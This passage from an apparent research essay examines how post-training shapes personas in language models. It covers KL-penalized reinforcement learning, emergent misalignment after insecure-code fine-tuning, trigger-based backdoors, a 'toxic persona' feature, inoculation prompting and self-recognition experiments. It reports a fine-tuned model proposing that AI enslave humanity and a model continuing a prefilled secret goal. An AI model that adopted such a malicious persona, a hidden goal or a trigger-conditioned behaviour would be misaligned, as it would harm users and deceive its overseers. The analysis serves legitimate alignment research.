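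The same measurements on the base version of Gemma gave nearly identical dimensions, which suggests that the model learned them in pretraining. But the base model was given answers that the post-trained version had written, so this result shows only that it distinguishes the roles in similar ways, not how it would produce them.

A model could have shared dimensions and still have some separate machinery. The router that Marks and colleagues imagine might use a model's position on the Assistant Axis to activate different weights for a consultant and a ghost. To test this, researchers could find weights that matter only when the model plays a ghost, delete them, and then steer the model back towards that role. If the model still played the ghost as well as before, those weights would not have been a separate ghost. The model would pass the removal test if it could no longer play the ghost but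 could still play the consultant and the other roles, and if deleting the consultant's weights impaired the consultant but not the ghost.

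## What post-training leaves of the mixture

Post-training makes the Assistant the default speaker. It might do this by raising the probability of a persona that the base model could already produce, leaving the others intact. It might instead damage the network's ability to produce the others, or build behaviour that belonged to no persona in the training text. These outcomes look the same in an ordinary conversation, because the Assistant answers in all of them. If post-training only selected a persona, the model should write other characters fluently once a prompt or a little further training makes them likely again. If it damaged the others, the model should still imitate them badly. If it built new behaviour, the model should sometimes respond differently from a predictor of human text.

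### Why outputs narrow

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that maximizing the reward alone does nothing to preserve variety. If one reply scores 1 and another 0.99, the average reward is highest when the model always gives the first. They argue that this collapse onto one reply would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search through all possible replies.

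Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, r(x) is the reward for reply x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises J is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This resembles the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, except that rewards take the place of training examples.

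Suppose a base model answers a request as one of three characters, and the reward depends only on which character replies. The table gives invented starting weights and the optimal weights for three values of β.

| Character | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.9997 |
| Curt | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.0003 |
| Insulting | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻⁴³ |

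None of the weights reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this always holds if the original model gives every option some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. In practice, nobody would see the insulting character by sampling from the model in the last column. But if the model still updates its weights by Bayes' rule, 22 sentences that are each a hundred times as likely from the insulting character as from the helpful one would be enough to raise even a weight of 10⁻⁴³ above the helpful character's.

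GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs because the target π\* is itself narrow. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a difference in reward of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely replies about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so a model that matched this target perfectly would show almost no variety. A common explanation for narrow outputs is that training settles on some good replies and drops the rest, because maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*), which is the mode-seeking direction. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because a large language model is flexible enough to come close to its target whichever direction it minimises.

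If two replies earn the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the ratio between their probabilities at the optimum is the same as it was originally, whatever the value of β. The optimum therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for producing either 1 or 2 in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model favoured. The researchers then raised the reward of the less likely answer by β times the log of the ratio between the two original probabilities, which makes both answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

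This supports their claim that the target matters, but the target can't account for everything. The formula keeps the base model's ratio, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. The penalty for such a move can be very small. If a base model split its probability equally between the two numbers, the penalty for dropping one would be β ln 2, or 0.0007 of a unit of reward when β is 0.001. Chance variation in the samples could easily outweigh that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and describes the penalty as merely opposing that pressure.

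*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also supports part of the usual explanation. It shows that minimising the mode-seeking divergence can move probability onto a subset of the likely outputs within a few training steps, even if the model could represent the whole target distribution. Mode-seeking may therefore describe the path of training, even if it doesn't describe where training would end.

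How closely real assistants follow the formula is uncertain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Narrowing also varies in degree. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on open-ended requests with two standard methods, the average number of distinct kinds of reply went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and 3.88 with the other, changes well within the margin of error.

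### Narrow in one role

How much post-training narrows a model's predictions depends heavily on who is speaking. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of next-token predictions in post-trained models. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats means that one has a probability of about 0.997. In simulated conversations, five post-trained models also made much more confident predictions during the Assistant's turns than during the user's. Some of the gap between replies and web text may arise because web pages are more varied. Still, the web-text result shows that the model could spread probability over many continuations after post-training.

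Post-training also narrows the range of topics within the Assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of the Llama model eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. In every case, the post-trained model produced its most common topic more often than the base model did and mentioned fewer topics overall.

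Other kinds of text can also appear in the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with many lines of code, as if the message had appeared in a program. They also cite an experiment in which an assistant asked to repeat a word many times eventually produced text resembling its pretraining data.

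When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal, so the fictional AI character probably came from pretraining. Because the opening words already implied a secret goal, the result shows that the model could still write such a character but doesn't show that the Assistant normally had a secret goal.

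### Narrow training that spreads

A small amount of further training can bring back harmful characters too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers also found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

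A 20% rate of harmful answers could arise because a malicious character takes over in a fifth of conversations, or because a single altered Assistant answers a fifth of questions badly. Researchers could distinguish these by asking several questions in one conversation. After one harmful answer, the next should very likely be harmful too if a malicious character has taken over, but the chance should stay near 20% if the Assistant gives bad answers at random.

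Two further experiments suggest that the original Assistant remains after fine-tuning, or at least that its replacement depends on context. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 preprint of the same research, reports that the misalignment disappeared when the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. When the researchers trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, the models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. The same weights could therefore produce an aligned or a misaligned character, so training had not simply overwritten one with the other.

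Marks and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Several features became more active in the misaligned models. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering with this feature strengthened or suppressed the misaligned behaviour.

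This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the network had learned earlier. It does not show that the toxic persona is a sub-model, because steering with a shared feature could have the same effects. The feature might also represent a trait common to many villains rather than one character.

*Inoculation prompting* applies the idea behind the security-class experiment. Developers keep the insecure code in the training examples but change the user's message to ask explicitly for insecure code. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned. They compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for bullying.

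The conditioning view explains this by what the code implies about its author. Suppose the network starts with weights of 0.98 on a helpful programmer, 0.015 on a careless one and 0.005 on a malicious one. If the user asked for ordinary code, the three would write insecure code with probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6. If the user asked for insecure code, the probabilities would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. The table gives the weights after three examples of insecure code, treated as independent evidence.

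| Programmer | Starting weight | User asked for ordinary code | User asked for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.979 |
| Careless | 0.015 | 0.271 | 0.015 |
| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.723 | 0.006 |

The result depends on the invented probabilities, so a real test would require measuring them in the base model and using them to predict how much fine-tuning would misalign the model.

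### Explanations without personas

Inoculation prompting may also have a simpler explanation. Cross-entropy training corrects unlikely tokens more strongly. If a token in flawed code had a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request for insecure code, the corrections would be 0.98 and 0.1. The inoculated examples would then change the network less, whatever they implied about the author. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing training with and without inoculation after each had changed the weights by the same amount.

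Another explanation is that training finds some solutions more easily than others. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026), a blog article, summarises research in which different fine-tuning runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution had a lower loss than one confined to the narrow task, and disturbing the network affected it less. On this account, which does not refer to a character, a network becomes broadly harmful because that is an efficient way to fit the examples.

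The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly fit this account. The researchers varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task to see whether training could reach a different solution, but found no strong runs that were better aligned and had a similar or lower training loss. Fine-tuning also shifted the network's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, as would be expected if the behaviour on both depended on a common change.

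The same study found that the network's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked with activity from either the pretrained model or the original instruction-tuned one. At least part of what determines which questions get harmful answers is therefore present after pretraining. It could be a set of personas, or some questions could just be closer to harmful topics.

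The efficiency account and the persona account can both be true. If pretraining has already taught a network to write malicious characters, increasing the weight on them may be the most efficient solution, and the toxic persona feature fits this possibility. The accounts would conflict if a network pretrained on text without malicious characters showed the same broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite a related experiment in which Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. The resulting assistants behaved worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. This shows that the characters in the pretraining text affect the finished assistant, though it doesn't show that every case of emergent misalignment depends on them.

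According to Nature Asia, the original researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour elsewhere, but how it spreads is still unclear.

### The Assistant outside its own turn

In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that led to a dice problem over the one that led to a program for mass poisoning, although it was continuing the user's turn, not the Assistant's.

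Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 prompts. They paired each of five tasks that the model preferred with each of five that it disliked. They wrote two versions of each pair, swapping which task was assigned to heads and which to tails, so that a bias towards the word "heads" would cancel out. They compared only the probabilities of the two outcomes, rescaled to add up to one. The post-trained model still favoured its preferred tasks, while the base model typically did not.

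In the shoggoth picture, the bias reflects the network's own preferences, which match the Assistant's. The bias could also come from predicting stories that suit the Assistant, or from "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to all the text the model generates. Persona leakage would not require the network to have goals of its own.

Varying the surrounding text could help separate these readings. If the flip decided which of two strangers had to do a task, with no assistant involved, a model that predicts stories favourable to the Assistant would probably not make either outcome more likely. Persona leakage might still shift the probabilities, because the traits would affect everything the model writes. A network with preferences of its own might favour an outcome only if that outcome affected what the network itself had to do. Pairs of harmless tasks would also be more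 informative, because a model that has learned to avoid text leading towards mass poisoning could pass the original test without having broader preferences.

Such avoidance also occurs outside conversations. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, it always changed the subject immediately. A model that only predicted documents would probably have written another instruction. A general filter could explain this result, but to explain the coin flips as well, it would have to do more than block harmful words.

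### Models reading their own text

During pretraining, a network never learns from its own output, so nothing rewards it for distinguishing its own text from anyone else's. G. and Lindsey argue that post-training changes this. They had five post-trained models each read replies to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and by the other four. Every model had lower entropy while reading its own replies than while reading any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this was true whether the replies appeared in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without chat formatting, although the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn. The base version showed no such gap.

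The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also traced it through successive versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model. It first appeared after training on example replies, but only in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected replies extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it.

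They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the model treats the Assistant's output as its own action. A simpler explanation is that post-training has made the Assistant an unusually predictable author. A single predictor that recognised this author's style would make more certain predictions when continuing the Assistant's text than when continuing other models' replies, which fit the style less well. The base model would show no gap, because its own samples imitate many authors and have no distinctive style. The effect appeared after training only on fixed examples, before the model had learned from any of its own output, which makes this explanation more plausible.

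Instructions to play a character changed the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told all five models to write as a pirate or a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect did not depend on the Assistant persona. When Llama wrote and read under various personas, its entropy was lower if the personas matched, and lowest if both were the default Assistant.

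G. and Lindsey found part of the mechanism. In both the base and post-trained models, tokens that were more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain, and steering along an internal representation of surprise had the same effect. But only the post-trained model, with chat formatting, became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

They also tested whether the model could report that someone else had begun its reply. For example, they asked Llama to describe a food of its choice but began its reply with "Haggis is". When they asked afterwards whether the opening had been inserted, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, depending on the topic. They then replaced its stored activity for the user's question with activity from a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and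 to 0.16 for the other.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the reply with an intention stored while it read the question. But the replacement activity came from a question that named haggis, so the model may have compared the reply with what the user seemed to have asked. A reply about haggis would then look normal even if the model had never formed an intention. A stronger test would use activity from two slightly different wordings of the same open question, where the model was going to choose a different food for each. The wording would have to differ because, as with twenty questions, two runs with the same text have identical activity before the first random choice.

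Replacing only the part of this activity related to surprise and entropy did not change the reports. The model's explicit reports therefore seem to depend on a different mechanism from the one that makes it more certain when reading its own text. This counts against a unified sense of self behind both results.

### The Assistant as a standard of comparison

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges authorship when it plays different characters. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas. It then read the summaries, either as the Assistant or as one of the personas, and answered whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for the Assistant's own summaries at ordinary sampling temperatures. The probability was 0.89 for a librarian's summaries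 and 0.05 for a pirate's.

A quantity called the entropy gap predicted these answers:

ΔH_p = H_Asst(text_p) − H_p(text_p)

Here text_p is a summary by persona p. H_Asst is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions when it reads the summary as the Assistant, and H_p is the average when it reads as the persona. A large gap means that the text is much less predictable for the Assistant than for its author. The gap's correlation with the probability of "Me" was −0.88 across ten personas and −0.81 across all 22, so the Assistant was less likely to claim text with a larger gap.

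These correlations are strong, but the personas form two loose groups, one of characters like librarians and professors and the other of characters like pirates and dragons. Any measure that separated the groups would correlate well with the answers. Entropy also can't be the only cue, because the model almost never claimed to have written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on them was very low.

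The same comparison failed when a pirate judged a dragon's text, though one would expect it to work if the model treated all personas alike. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For such distinctive characters, the best predictor compared the judging character's entropy with the *Assistant's* on the same text, regardless of who wrote it. G. tried other personas in place of the Assistant, but none worked as well overall. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

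This suggests that post-training has made the Assistant a reference point for other personas, not just the most probable persona. G. speculates that the model performs a kind of Bayesian test between the character it is playing and the Assistant, because the Assistant is the only alternative it can easily evaluate. But the study didn't test this mechanism, and it used only one model. The Assistant was also a poor reference for characters close to it, ranking between 15th and 22nd out of 23.

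Another result fits the older picture of a predictor with adjustable weights. G. asked the model to answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then read each answer under instructions to be a helpful assistant. The first 20 tokens were two to three times as surprising as they were under instructions to play the matching character, but the difference shrank as the model read on. A model would behave this way if it began with most of its weight on the Assistant and then shifted weight towards the other character. So the model could apparently still infer another character from the text after post-training.

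### Features that appear after pretraining

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that the two models share most of their features. But some features are new. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features for refusing requests, responding to false information, answering questions about the model's emotions, and representing the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's.

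Post-training creates some new features, so it does more than change the weights on existing authors. These features' small share, less than 1% in the study by Minder and colleagues (2025), is a poor guide to their importance. G. cites earlier work in which a single direction in the network's activity controlled whether a model refused requests, so one new feature could affect many conversations. The low percentage could also be misleading because, as Marks and colleagues warn, features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Current methods would then understate how much post-training changes the model.

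Researchers also don't know whether the new features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch. A refusal feature might be one of the Assistant's traits, or part of a filter that acts whoever is speaking. To find out, researchers could switch the feature off while the model plays another character or continues a document with no characters, and see whether refusals change there too.

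### Heavier reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The formula for the optimum suggests that this could leave much of the mixture intact. Suppose a base model gives equal weights to a careful student who solves a problem 90% of the time and a careless one who solves it 50% of the time. If only correct answers earn a reward and β is very small, the optimal model always gives a correct answer, but the careless student's weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. A polite and a rude mathematician who solved the problem equally often would keep their original weights.

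Real training uses the same weights for every problem, so successes on many problems may count together as evidence about one author. If ten problems counted this way, the careful student would be favoured by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to one. The same training could therefore preserve a persona or nearly eliminate it, depending on how the network generalises across problems.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives another reason why reinforcement learning might preserve old behaviour. Training on example replies makes the examples more likely and the model's previous behaviour less likely. Reinforcement learning adjusts replies that the model already produces, so it can improve one kind of reply without disturbing another. But the model can't learn from a persona that it never samples, so this would protect dormant personas only if changes to shared weights did not damage them.

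Evidence about whether post-training teaches new abilities is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. This suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. But they also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. A network that can learn new chess skills might also learn ways of pursuing a goal that belong to none of its personas.

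In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning widened the entropy gap between the model's own text and other models' text, most strongly outside the Assistant's turn. If that trend continued, the Assistant could become less like one role among many and more like a setting that affects everything the model does. But G. and Lindsey mostly used simple prompts and models much less capable than the best ones. They did not study agents that spend hours writing code and reading files, search results and error messages, and whose contexts therefore mix the model's own words with large amounts of text it did not write.
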